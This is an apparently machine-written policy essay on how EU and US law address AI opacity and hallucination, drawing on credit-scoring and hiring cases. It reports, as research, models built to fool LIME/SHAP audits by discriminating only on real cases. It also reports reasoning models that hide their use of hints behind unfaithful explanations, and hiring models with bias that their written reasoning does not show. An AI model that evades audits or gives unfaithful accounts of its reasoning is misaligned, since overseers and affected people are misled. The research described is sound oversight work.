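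A lender can also abuse the method. Almada (2023), in *Governing the Black Box of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that explanation tools are open to manipulation outside the laboratory. Slack and colleagues demonstrated this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020). LIME and SHAP, two popular tools, feed a model slightly altered inputs and measure how its output changes. Slack and colleagues built models that detected these artificial inputs and discriminated by race only on real cases. Almada concludes that companies should first have to disclose how they develop and use a system, because this makes the explanations much harder to manipulate.

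Large language models are harder still to interpret. Researchers look for patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to recognisable ideas, and trace how one pattern affects the next. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found an internal step representing Texas before the answer, Austin. When they replaced that step with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento, which is good evidence that they had read the step correctly. But the method gave them a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only part of the calculation.

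The same researchers asked the model how it had added two numbers. It described the method children learn at school, but its internal steps were different. A lender using such a model could not rely on the model's own explanation for refusing Ana. As of 2026, researchers can interpret parts of a large model, sometimes very convincingly, but nobody could reliably comply with a law that required a complete account of one answer.

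### From the White Paper to the AI Act

The European Commission used the phrase in its 2020 White Paper on AI, the policy document that prepared the way for the AI Act. It listed "opacity ('black box-effect')" as a characteristic of many AI technologies, along with complexity, unpredictability and partly autonomous behaviour. The Commission worried that authorities and affected people might be unable to verify how a system had contributed to a decision, and so whether anyone had broken the law. People who suffered harm might not get the evidence they needed to go to court.

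All three of Ana's obstacles could cause that problem. But the paper described opacity as a characteristic of the technology, which made a lender's decision to keep its scorecard secret look like a feature of the software.

The paper also reported that more than 350 organisations had tried out a checklist for trustworthy AI. Their feedback showed that existing law in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. The AI Act has rules on each of these.

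The phrase "black box" does not appear in the provisions that deal with opacity. *Recital 72* refers to "opacity and complexity" and proposes to address them by giving information to *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. *Article 13* makes this a duty, requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Each system must also come with instructions that cover its purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people.

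A user can interpret an output without knowing how the system produced it. For example, if a bank knows from the instructions that one in ten applicants with a score of 72 fails to repay, it can interpret that score without knowing why a particular applicant received it. The instructions must describe a system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which seems to allow systems without that ability.

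Article 13 therefore deals mainly with secrecy between the seller of a system and its buyer, and to some extent with complexity. It does not help Ana. The Commission's 2021 proposal required transparency for "users", which an ordinary reader might take to include her, but the proposal defined a user as whoever operates the system under their own authority. The final text uses the less misleading word "deployers". Under the revised timetable, Article 13 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems that form part of products such as lifts and toys.

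Ana's own right is in *Article 86*. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of most kinds of Annex III system to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected thinks the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. If that person asks, the deployer must explain what part the system played in reaching the decision and what the decision mainly rested on. This wording doesn't require an account of the model's internal steps. The manager who copied the computer's answer would have to admit it, which may be more useful to Ana than a diagram of the model's trees.

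An opinion published by AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, observes that this right entered the Act with little discussion of what it implied, though BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, had campaigned for it. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC worries that the right could become a formality. It wants deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request and, if they refuse to explain, to give reasons within a short, fixed period.

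The first of these proposals addresses hidden use, because people who don't know to ask can't benefit from a right that depends on asking. The Act also requires deployers of Annex III systems to tell people when they use such a system to make or help make a decision about them. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted data-protection law as including a right to an explanation, in a case about a refused phone contract.

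### Who has to prove what

The evidence problems raised in the White Paper led to two proposals in September 2022. One was the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. In explaining it, the Commission used "black box" again, as a name for the opacity that makes it difficult or too expensive for victims to identify who is responsible and prove their case. The directive would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. It would have applied to organisations that use AI as well as those that build it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

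The other proposal became law as the EU's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for damage from defective products even if they were not at fault.

Suppose a heating controller that learns a household's habits overheats a boiler and burns down a flat. The owner would go through several steps:

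1. The owner presents enough facts to make the claim plausible, and the court orders the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the evidence in an understandable form, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the controller was defective.
2. If the manufacturer hands over everything but the owner still faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect or its link to the fire, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity, the owner has to show only that the defect or the link is likely. The court must then presume it.
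3. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that faulty wiring started the fire.

The disclosure order deals with secrecy, and the presumption deals with complexity. Hidden use of AI matters much less here, because the owner can blame the controller without knowing that it contained AI.

The directive stops short of making the manufacturer prove its product safe. Article 10 starts from the rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, and recital 48 describes the aim as easing the burden while "avoiding a reversal". Under that recital, claimants must argue that proof is excessively difficult but don't have to prove that it is. They also don't have to explain an AI system's characteristics or why those make the case harder. One of the recital's examples of complexity is a causal link that a claimant could prove only by explaining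 the inner workings of an AI system.

A manufacturer also faces a presumption that its product was defective if it leaves out legally required equipment for logging the product's operation. So the drafters dealt with opaque systems, which engineers call black boxes, partly by requiring something like an aircraft's black box, the flight recorder.

The maker of a model that even experts cannot understand might still avoid liability. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, and the model's maker could try that argument. The directive sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a company cannot rely on its own ignorance. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should also remain liable for the harm. But recitals are not binding, and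 courts will have to decide how this one fits with the defence. Finland will not allow the defence, according to *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a survey of national legislation by the law firm Reed Smith. Finland and Sweden have also proposed softer wording than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the directive's aim of uniform rules.

The directive applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, so no court has yet used these presumptions. By the summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished writing the directive into national law.

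The directive changes nothing for Ana because it covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost data. Under Recital 24, discrimination, privacy violations and purely financial losses do not trigger liability by themselves. The EU's strongest response to the black box problem therefore leaves out credit scoring, the example people often use to explain it. The AI Liability Directive would have helped with some claims of that kind, though Ana would still have had to show that someone was at fault.

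In October 2026 the European Parliament debated reviving that proposal. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist, called its withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Kokalari's answer is incomplete because the AI Act can lead to fines and explanations but gives victims no right to damages.

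By then the debate had shifted away from opacity. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) links the renewed interest in liability to incidents in which AI agents caused harm during testing. The Product Liability Directive fits these incidents poorly. It compensates only individuals, so a company like Hugging Face could not claim under it, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it never put the product on the market or into service. Victims may therefore have no claim under the directive even when they know which company's agents were responsible.

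### The American texts

The United States had regulated credit decisions for decades before anyone called a credit model a black box. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a lender that refuses an application to give the applicant the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency for consumer lending, applied this rule to AI in a May 2022 circular, which it announced as protection from "black-box credit models". The circular uses "black box" only as another name for models that are hard to interpret, and its conclusion does not depend on the label. A lender may not use a model for a credit decision if the model is too complex for the lender to give accurate reasons. The circular also warns that after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to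 check how accurate the explanations are.

A second circular, in 2023, told lenders not to explain a denial by picking the closest reason from a sample list. If a model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "insufficient income" is not an accurate reason.

Both circulars made the lender responsible for dealing with complexity, but they didn't require anyone to publish a model. The duty comes from the regulation, which the circulars only interpreted, so it doesn't depend on their staying in force. But the official commentary on Regulation B lets a lender name a factor without explaining how it counted, so Ana's letter could list "length of residence" with no further explanation.

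In June 2019, at a US Senate subcommittee hearing on how internet platforms choose what people see, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram told senators not to expect a humanly understandable account of what powerful AI does inside. Later that year the subcommittee's chairman, John Thune, introduced the Filter Bubble Transparency Act. The bill defined an "opaque algorithm" as a ranking system that used personal data the user had not expressly provided for that purpose, regardless of whether anyone could understand the algorithm. It would have required platforms to notify users and offer a version that did not use such data.

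The bill therefore addressed hidden use of data. A very simple formula could have counted as "opaque" under it, while a neural network that relied only on what people typed in might not have. This was sensible drafting, since a platform knows which data it uses but might argue for years about whether its algorithm is comprehensible. However, anyone who knew only the defined term would have misjudged what the bill covered.

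Another 2019 bill, the Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, dealt with secrecy. Prosecutors sometimes rely on software that matches DNA samples, and its makers have refused to let defendants examine it, claiming it is a trade secret. The bill would have stopped them from withholding evidence in criminal cases on that ground. Neither bill became law.

State laws on automated decisions tend to combine notice with some explanation. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers that use AI to assess video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. Colorado's AI Act, as enacted in 2024, required more. Deployers had to tell people before using a high-risk system to make an important decision about them. If the decision was unfavorable, the deployer had to give the principal reasons, explain how far the system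 had contributed, and offer a chance to correct wrong data and to appeal. These duties address hidden use and complexity, but Colorado's act preserved some secrecy by protecting trade secrets.

California's privacy agency finished its regulations on "automated decisionmaking technology" in 2025. From January 2027, businesses must give advance notice and, on request, information about the logic of the decision. But the rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If Ana's manager really had studied the score alongside the rest of her file, they would probably not apply, and the use of a score could stay hidden.

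### Does the box hide the people around it?

Novelli, Floridi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Artificial in "Artificial Intelligence"* that the phrase "black box" misleads lawmakers. An AI system in use includes the people who chose the data, set the targets and decided how to act on the output. Calling it a black box suggests a closed container, so lawmakers treat transparency and responsibility as concerns about the model inside, separate from its development and use.

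The researcher Maya Indira Ganesh, whom HOLO quotes, similarly observed that people who think of AI as a black box ask for explainable algorithms rather than accountable institutions. Almada also finds that the metaphor leads regulators to emphasise technical sources of opacity. IFOW's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) argues that the AI Act's two main roles, provider and deployer, have begun to crowd out consumers, citizens and workers, though it does not blame the metaphor.

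The White Paper fits the argument well because it treated opacity as a property of the technology. Article 13 also fits, at least in part, because its basic test is whether a deployer can interpret the system's output.

The liability rules are the best evidence against Novelli and colleagues' fear that opacity will help the companies that choose it, because these rules count opacity against those companies. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant can be compensated without anyone having to examine how the product works inside. The claimant can pursue the manufacturer, the maker of a faulty component, the importer and sometimes the distributor or an online platform, and the manufacturer is responsible for its decision to build a product that can behave unexpectedly. The American credit rules also hold the lender responsible, however its model works.

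But the directive is aimed at makers, and many of the important choices are made by the organisation using the system. Suppose the lender bought its scoring model from another firm and set the pass mark at 60 itself. Ana scored 55, so she would have got the loan with the same model if the pass mark had been 50. The model's maker did nothing wrong, the lender is not a manufacturer, and the directive does not cover Ana's kind of loss. The withdrawn AI Liability Directive would at least have applied to organisations that use AI, if they were at fault.

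Information rights can also fail to reveal the pass mark. An American notice of principal reasons would list facts about Ana, such as the missed payment, but not the lender's decision about how much risk to accept. Article 86 is better on this point, because the "main elements of the decision" could reasonably include the pass mark and who set it. Whether Ana is told will depend on how companies and courts interpret those words.

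## Have the rules aimed at black boxes made decisions easier to understand?

Ana's best chance of an explanation in Europe comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is older than the AI Act and has applied since 2018. Article 22 bans decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect someone, unless a contract requires them, a law with safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed to them. When a company makes such a decision, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about a refused loan.

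### Two credit scores in court

A lender turned down a German applicant, known in the case as OQ, after getting negative information about her from the credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay. When OQ asked to see her data, SCHUFA told her her score and broadly described its methods. It refused to reveal which facts it had used or how much each had counted, because it considered these trade secrets. It also said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

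On that view, nobody owed OQ an explanation. SCHUFA knew how the score worked but hadn't made the decision, and the lender that made it didn't know how the score worked. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU closed this gap by treating the calculation of the score as a decision whenever the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A credit agency in that position needs one of the three exceptions and has to answer the applicant's questions itself.

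The ruling depends on how lenders use a score, so judges can apply it without knowing whether the model is simple or complex. A lender that actually weighs the score against other evidence may fall outside the ruling, and an applicant will struggle to find out whether her lender does this. In 2025 SCHUFA announced a new score based on 12 criteria, with points that people could add up themselves. The ruling had not required a simpler model, but such a score would help OQ more than any description of the old one.

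In February 2025 the Court considered what an explanation must contain. A phone company had refused an Austrian customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The agency told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its duty, even though the agency had told CK nothing more.

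CK went to court again, and the Vienna judges saw clear signs that the agency's account was false. The score it had sent her showed very good credit, but the assessment made for the phone company was that she could not afford €10 a month. A court-appointed expert listed what CK would need to check the result: the data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same method in the six months before and after hers.

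The CJEU took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK had a right to a concise explanation, which she could understand, of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would meet that standard, because most people would not understand them. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might accept a statement of how much different personal data would have changed the result.

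For Ana's 2,000 decision trees, the statement could be that she would have passed without the recent move, or that she would have passed without the missed payment. She would learn more from either statement than from the trees. But both are true, and if the lender had wrongly recorded the move and mentioned only the missed payment, Ana would not learn of the mistake.

The Court also limited the trade-secret defence. A company that considers part of the explanation secret must give that part to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep its general rule that a trade secret defeats the right of access. The Vienna judges had asked whether they could use a "black box" as a safeguard, meaning a confidential procedure in which only the authority or court saw the protected information. The Court of Justice approved much the same procedure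 without using the phrase.

The case then went back to Vienna, more than five years after CK won her first ruling. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract that far, and most would probably have believed the first score the agency sent.

### Choosing the reasons for an American refusal

American lenders owe specific reasons for a refusal under Regulation B, however complex the model, and the official commentary on the rule accepts two ways to pick them from a scoring system. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. Suppose another applicant, Ben, scores 55 on a scorecard with a pass mark of 60:

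| Factor | Ben's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 10 | 22 | 12 | 30 | 20 |
| Time at address | 5 | 20 | 15 | 18 | 13 |
| Income | 40 | 19 | none | 25 | none |

The main reason for Ben's rejection is his time at his address if the lender compares him with applicants who narrowly passed, and his payment history if it compares him with all applicants. A careful lender would name both. But the commentary says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant, and in a model with hundreds of inputs, the choice of comparison group can determine which four appear in the letter.

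The sum also works only if the points for each factor don't depend on the other factors. In Ana's trees, how much a move lowered the score depended on whether the applicant had also missed a payment. The lender therefore needs an approximation such as Shapley values before it can name any reason, and the applicant sees only the resulting reasons.

Ben would not learn from his letter that he was five points short or what would have made up the difference. A European explanation of the kind the Court suggested could include both. But he gets his reasons from the lender that refused him, and he doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated.

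### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), the state's original AI Act, would have extended reasons of this kind to decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and health care.

The duty never took effect. According to CFO Dive, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing that its term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, about two months before the act was due to apply, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. Legislators then rewrote the whole act, and Governor Jared Polis signed the new version, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

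| | SB 24-205 (2024, never applied) | SB 26-189 (duties start 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | High-risk AI systems | Technology that computes an output from personal data and "materially influences" an important decision |
| What a refused person receives | The principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of data | A plain-language description of the decision and the tool's role |
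| What the person can ask for | Correction of data, and an appeal with human review if technically feasible | Details of the tool and data, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Duties to look for bias | Yearly impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination | None |

The new definition in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) avoids the disputed verb "infers" and requires only that a tool process personal data and use "computation". The act exempts calculators, spell-checkers, and spreadsheets that need human analysis and don't use machine learning. A lender that kept Ana's first scorecard in such a spreadsheet might have no duties to her under the act, even if the scorecard was secret.

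The change to the explanation is a loss for applicants. Suppose an employer writes that software ranked 300 applications and a recruiter interviewed the top 20. That describes the decision and the tool's role, but the applicant ranked 21st still doesn't know why she was ranked there. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Colorado Revises Its AI Act* counts explanation among the rights that the new act largely keeps, which overstates what the text provides. The act does require that a human reviewer have enough information to understand the "principal factors" behind the tool's output, so a company employee may know more about the rejection than the applicant does.

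Colorado's attorney general has proposed restoring reasons to the notice. Draft rules of August 2026 would require it to give the principal reasons "with specificity" and describe the roles of the AI and any human reviewers, according to *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026), an analysis by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips. The analysis warns that employers will not be able to use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor cannot supply the principal reasons for an individual output.

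That rule would be much stronger than the statute's text. An employer could object that the attorney general may only "clarify and implement" the disclosure duties, and that legislators deliberately removed the requirement to give reasons. The attorney general could answer that the act's stated aims include giving consumers "meaningful and understandable information". The final rules are due by 1 January 2027, the day the duties begin.

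The one useful thing the new act adds to federal law for Ana is that, along with the reasons for her refusal, she would learn that a computer had produced the score. A lender can meet its Colorado duties with the federal refusal notice if that notice covers what the state requires, which it can do by adding a short statement that an automated tool influenced the decision.

Nobody would routinely check what the consumer was told. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. A company that withholds a trade secret must tell the consumer it has done so. The 2024 act would also have required the company to state its basis for withholding it. Neither version routinely requires the secret to be sent to a court or regulator, whereas EU law now does.

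### Can a tool give its real reasons?

A hiring tool built on a large language model can supply "principal reasons" for rejecting any candidate. The employer asks the model why it rejected a candidate, and the model writes a fluent paragraph about gaps in her experience. If the attorney general accepts such paragraphs, almost every vendor will pass the test in the draft rules.

An explanation of an automated decision may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not name the things that actually changed the output. A language model writes an explanation as it writes everything else, one likely piece of text after another. Given a candidate's file and its own verdict, it can produce a sensible link between them whether or not it reached the verdict that way. Training tends to favour explanations that people find convincing, which may not be faithful. Older tools such as LIME have a different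 weakness, because they report a simple formula that only approximates the model's behaviour around one case.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic measured the problem in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. If a model changed its answer to the hinted one, the hint had very probably influenced it. The researchers then checked whether the reasoning the model wrote before answering mentioned using the hint.

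In tests that planted hints in exam questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet admitted using the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning usually presented the answer as the result of working through the question. The unfaithful accounts were longer on average than the faithful ones, so a detailed explanation was not a sign of an honest one. These models date from early 2025, and the rates will differ for newer models and real work. Still, a lawyer who relied on such an account to learn why a model gave an answer would have been misled more often than not.

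*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports a bias closer to the concerns of employment law. Language models screened job applicants whose files differed only in the race and gender suggested by their names. When the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company and a demand to be selective, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, with differences of up to 12% in interview rates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of this bias.

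A white man rejected by such a tool could have received a specific, well-written and false explanation, and reading it more carefully would not have helped him. The researchers found the bias by comparing outcomes across groups, without needing the model's reasons.

### New York City's outside test

New York City's hiring-tool law, Local Law 144, relies on that kind of comparison. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions in the city have had to get the tools independently audited at least once a year, publish a summary of the audit, and tell candidates that they use the tools, but they do not have to explain individual rejections.

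The auditor calculates an *impact ratio* for each sex and each racial or ethnic group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group. If a tool passes 400 of 1,000 men and 240 of 800 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, and the ratio for women is 0.75. The calculation works equally well for a scorecard and for a model that nobody understands. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though anyone who thinks it discriminates can sue under other laws.

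For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. New York City's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole basis for a decision, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet this test. Someone who finds no audit on a company's website therefore can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided that its tool is exempt or doesn't use one.

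Enforcement was weak too. An audit by the New York State Comptroller, published in December 2025, found that the city agency in charge had received only two complaints in two years. Candidates who didn't know that a tool had screened them had no reason to complain. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. When the auditors called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, staff sent three-quarters of the calls to the wrong place.

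### Grounds for a challenge, or a plausible story

Supporters of explanation duties focus first on the individual. One supporter said in the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado's Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology* that people who lose a job, a home or their health cover through automated technology "deserve to know what criteria went into that decision" and to correct mistakes. The Court of Justice reasoned similarly in CK's case that people can't properly use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision if they don't understand why the company made it.

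This argument is strongest when the company has a fact wrong. If a lender tells an applicant that a recent move counted against her, and she has never moved, she knows enough to dispute the decision, even if the lender explains only roughly how much each factor counted. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that notices can also help people bring discrimination claims, because they at least reveal that a tool played a part in the decision.

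*Reclaiming transparency* (Busuioc, Curtin and Almada, 2022) criticizes lawmakers for changing what transparency means in AI policy. It used to mean disclosure, which let outsiders see the documents themselves, but now a company can claim to be transparent by describing something that stays hidden, and nobody outside checks the description. The paper is about the draft AI Act, but its warning fits what happened to CK, whose credit agency sent her a flattering score that contradicted the one it had sold.

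In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, a tax authority's algorithm disproportionately flagged people with a migration background. Officials told victims who challenged it that they could not see the algorithm's inputs, and reportedly defended decisions on the ground that the algorithm had made them. The families did not get even a plausible explanation.

Much of the disagreement is about who should read the material. The Court was right that a formula is useless to most applicants. Busuioc and colleagues expect journalists, academics and campaign groups to read it on the applicants' behalf, and a consumer group with the formula and a few thousand scores might discover in an afternoon what CK spent years trying to establish. The Court's solution to trade secrets partly provides this outside scrutiny, since a regulator or judge can compare the explanation with the original, but only when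 someone brings a case and the authority has staff who can follow the mathematics.

There is less support for the complaint that explanation duties draw effort away from testing. Colorado's 2024 act required both impact assessments and notices, so one law can require both. The legislature later dropped the assessments and kept the notices, which fits the complaint, but the Future of Privacy Forum attributes the cuts mainly to worries about compliance costs, along with a wider turn against regulation. New York's experience also suggests that a duty to test does little by itself if employers decide whether it applies to them.

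Explanations cannot replace the tests, though, because the reasons given to one person don't show how anyone else was treated. The Colorado General Assembly kept existing discrimination law in force for decisions that automated tools influence, and voided any contract clause that shifts a company's own liability for such discrimination to its supplier or customer. From 2027, a rejected applicant there should know that a tool was involved. To show that it treated her group worse, she will need figures on the other applicants, but the yearly impact assessments that might have contained them are no longer required.

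## How have laws and regulators dealt with "hallucination"?

Engineers, journalists and lawmakers use "hallucination" to mean any fluent but false output from an AI system, such as an invented court judgment, a crime that nobody committed, a software package that does not exist, or a convincing but false reason for rejecting a job applicant. Laws aimed at black boxes help people find out why a system gave an answer. Hallucination is a different problem, because the reader has an answer and no reason to doubt it.

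### Why a model states falsehoods

Language models first learn to predict the next piece of text. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) showed that this training produces false statements even if every sentence in the training data is true. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI.

A model learns spelling well because the same patterns recur throughout its training data, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a person's birthday never appeared in the data, the model has still learned that a date comes after "was born on", so it will supply a plausible one, even though only one of the 365 possible dates is right.

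The mathematics connects producing statements with sorting them. Suppose a tester mixes equal numbers of true and false statements, and counts the model as accepting a statement whenever the model gives it more than a set probability. A model that rarely produces falsehoods must give them low probabilities, so it would also sort the mixture well. It follows that a model that sorts badly will produce falsehoods:

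rate of false outputs ≳ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

The 2 appears because the true and false statements each make up half of the mixture. The full theorem subtracts two corrections, which are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data.

Kalai and colleagues also proved, in a simplified setting, that for facts without a pattern, the rate of false outputs is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear thousands of times.

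Later training reduces these errors, but the usual tests undermine it by rewarding guesses. Most give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that is 10% sure of an answer gains 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess averages 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 points, and "I don't know" becomes the better choice. With a penalty of L points, guessing is better only when the chance of being right is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

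Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard on four leading models, using 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and gave a final answer only if the two matched. This reduced both errors and right answers, so a developer who looked only at the usual score would have rejected it. When the researchers wrote the scoring rule into each question, the safeguard raised the score at every error penalty they tried. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when the penalty was 3 points or more, so they would have done better by answering "I don't know" every time.

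Some false outputs therefore result from how developers score and select their models, which developers can change. Doing so would make their products decline to answer more often, which customers may not like.

### How often it happens

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether the software packages that AI models recommend exist, using about 40,000 outputs from each of five models. Depending on the model, 3.63% to 5.02% of the packages named did not exist. The lowest rate was practically the same as that of the best model in a 2024 study. These errors are dangerous because an attacker can publish harmful code under a name that models tend to make up.

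The ranking depended on what the researchers counted. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest share of invented names but the lowest share of outputs containing one, mainly because it refused almost a third of the requests.

Other tests have produced very different figures. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* gave 57 models the names of 200 microbes that do not exist and told them they could answer "NA". A third of the answers classified the microbe anyway, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 92%. In *PhantomBench* (2026), models invented something 33.4% of the time when asked what a non-existent concept meant, but 16.2% when asked whether it existed. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not calculate an average rate, partly because the sources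 defined hallucination differently.

A law that limited hallucinations to 5% would have no clear meaning unless it also specified which questions to test, what unit to count and how to treat refusals.

### What the word suggests

A person who hallucinates sees or hears something that isn't there. A language model has no eyes or ears, and it produces an invented birthday by the same process as a correct one. The metaphor makes the error sound like an illness that nobody caused.

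Novelli and colleagues, who also objected to "black box", argue that "hallucination" hides how many errors are foreseeable results of deliberate choices. They propose "deferential hazards", meaning risks that arise because a system's design leads people to defer to its answers. This term draws regulators' attention to a system's confident tone and its failure to say "I don't know", but few people outside a university would understand it without an explanation.

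The US standards institute, NIST, chose "confabulation" in its 2024 guidance on generative AI. Psychiatrists use that word for false memories that fill a gap in memory, without intent to deceive. It describes a chatbot's invented birthday better than "hallucination" does. But von Csefalvay, in *Just noise in the neurons*, calls it just as bad because it also compares software to a damaged mind. Some philosophers prefer "bullshit", in Harry Frankfurt's sense of talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk About Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words because they think the human mind is the wrong comparison.

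"Bullshit" at least does not suggest an accident, but it describes the software as indifferent to truth, while a court would want to know whether the company was indifferent. A drafter can avoid this problem by defining the output without referring to a mind. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models", a definition that would work in a statute with almost any term.

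### A "known issue" in the Senate

In late October 2025 Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, questioned Markham Erickson, a Google vice president, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. Gemma, a Google model meant for developers, had generated false claims that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had publicly defended him. According to the letter Blackburn sent to Google's chief executive the next day, Erickson answered that hallucinations were a known issue and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them".

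Blackburn had since found that Gemma also generated a false sexual assault allegation against her, with links that led to error pages and unrelated articles. In a letter that Capitol Releases quotes, she called this "not a harmless 'hallucination'" but defamation. Axios' *Google responds to Sen. Blackburn in AI "hallucination" clash* (2025) reports Google's reply that the whole industry had the problem, and that trouble arises when consumers use models intended only for developers and researchers. On 21 November she wrote again, complaining that Google had not meaningfully responded.

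The two sides disagreed about the law as well as the word. Calling the falsehood a "hallucination" presented it as a technical fault that engineers were repairing, while calling it "defamation" presented it as a wrong for which Google owed the victim something. Erickson's answer may have helped Google more in the hearing than it would in a lawsuit. A victim who sues for negligence usually has to show that the company could have foreseen the harm, and calling the problem a known issue concedes much of that.

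### "Truthful outputs"

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, to issue a policy statement explaining when federal law overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in IAPP's *A view from DC*). The order gave Colorado's AI Act as an example, saying the act might force models to produce "false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

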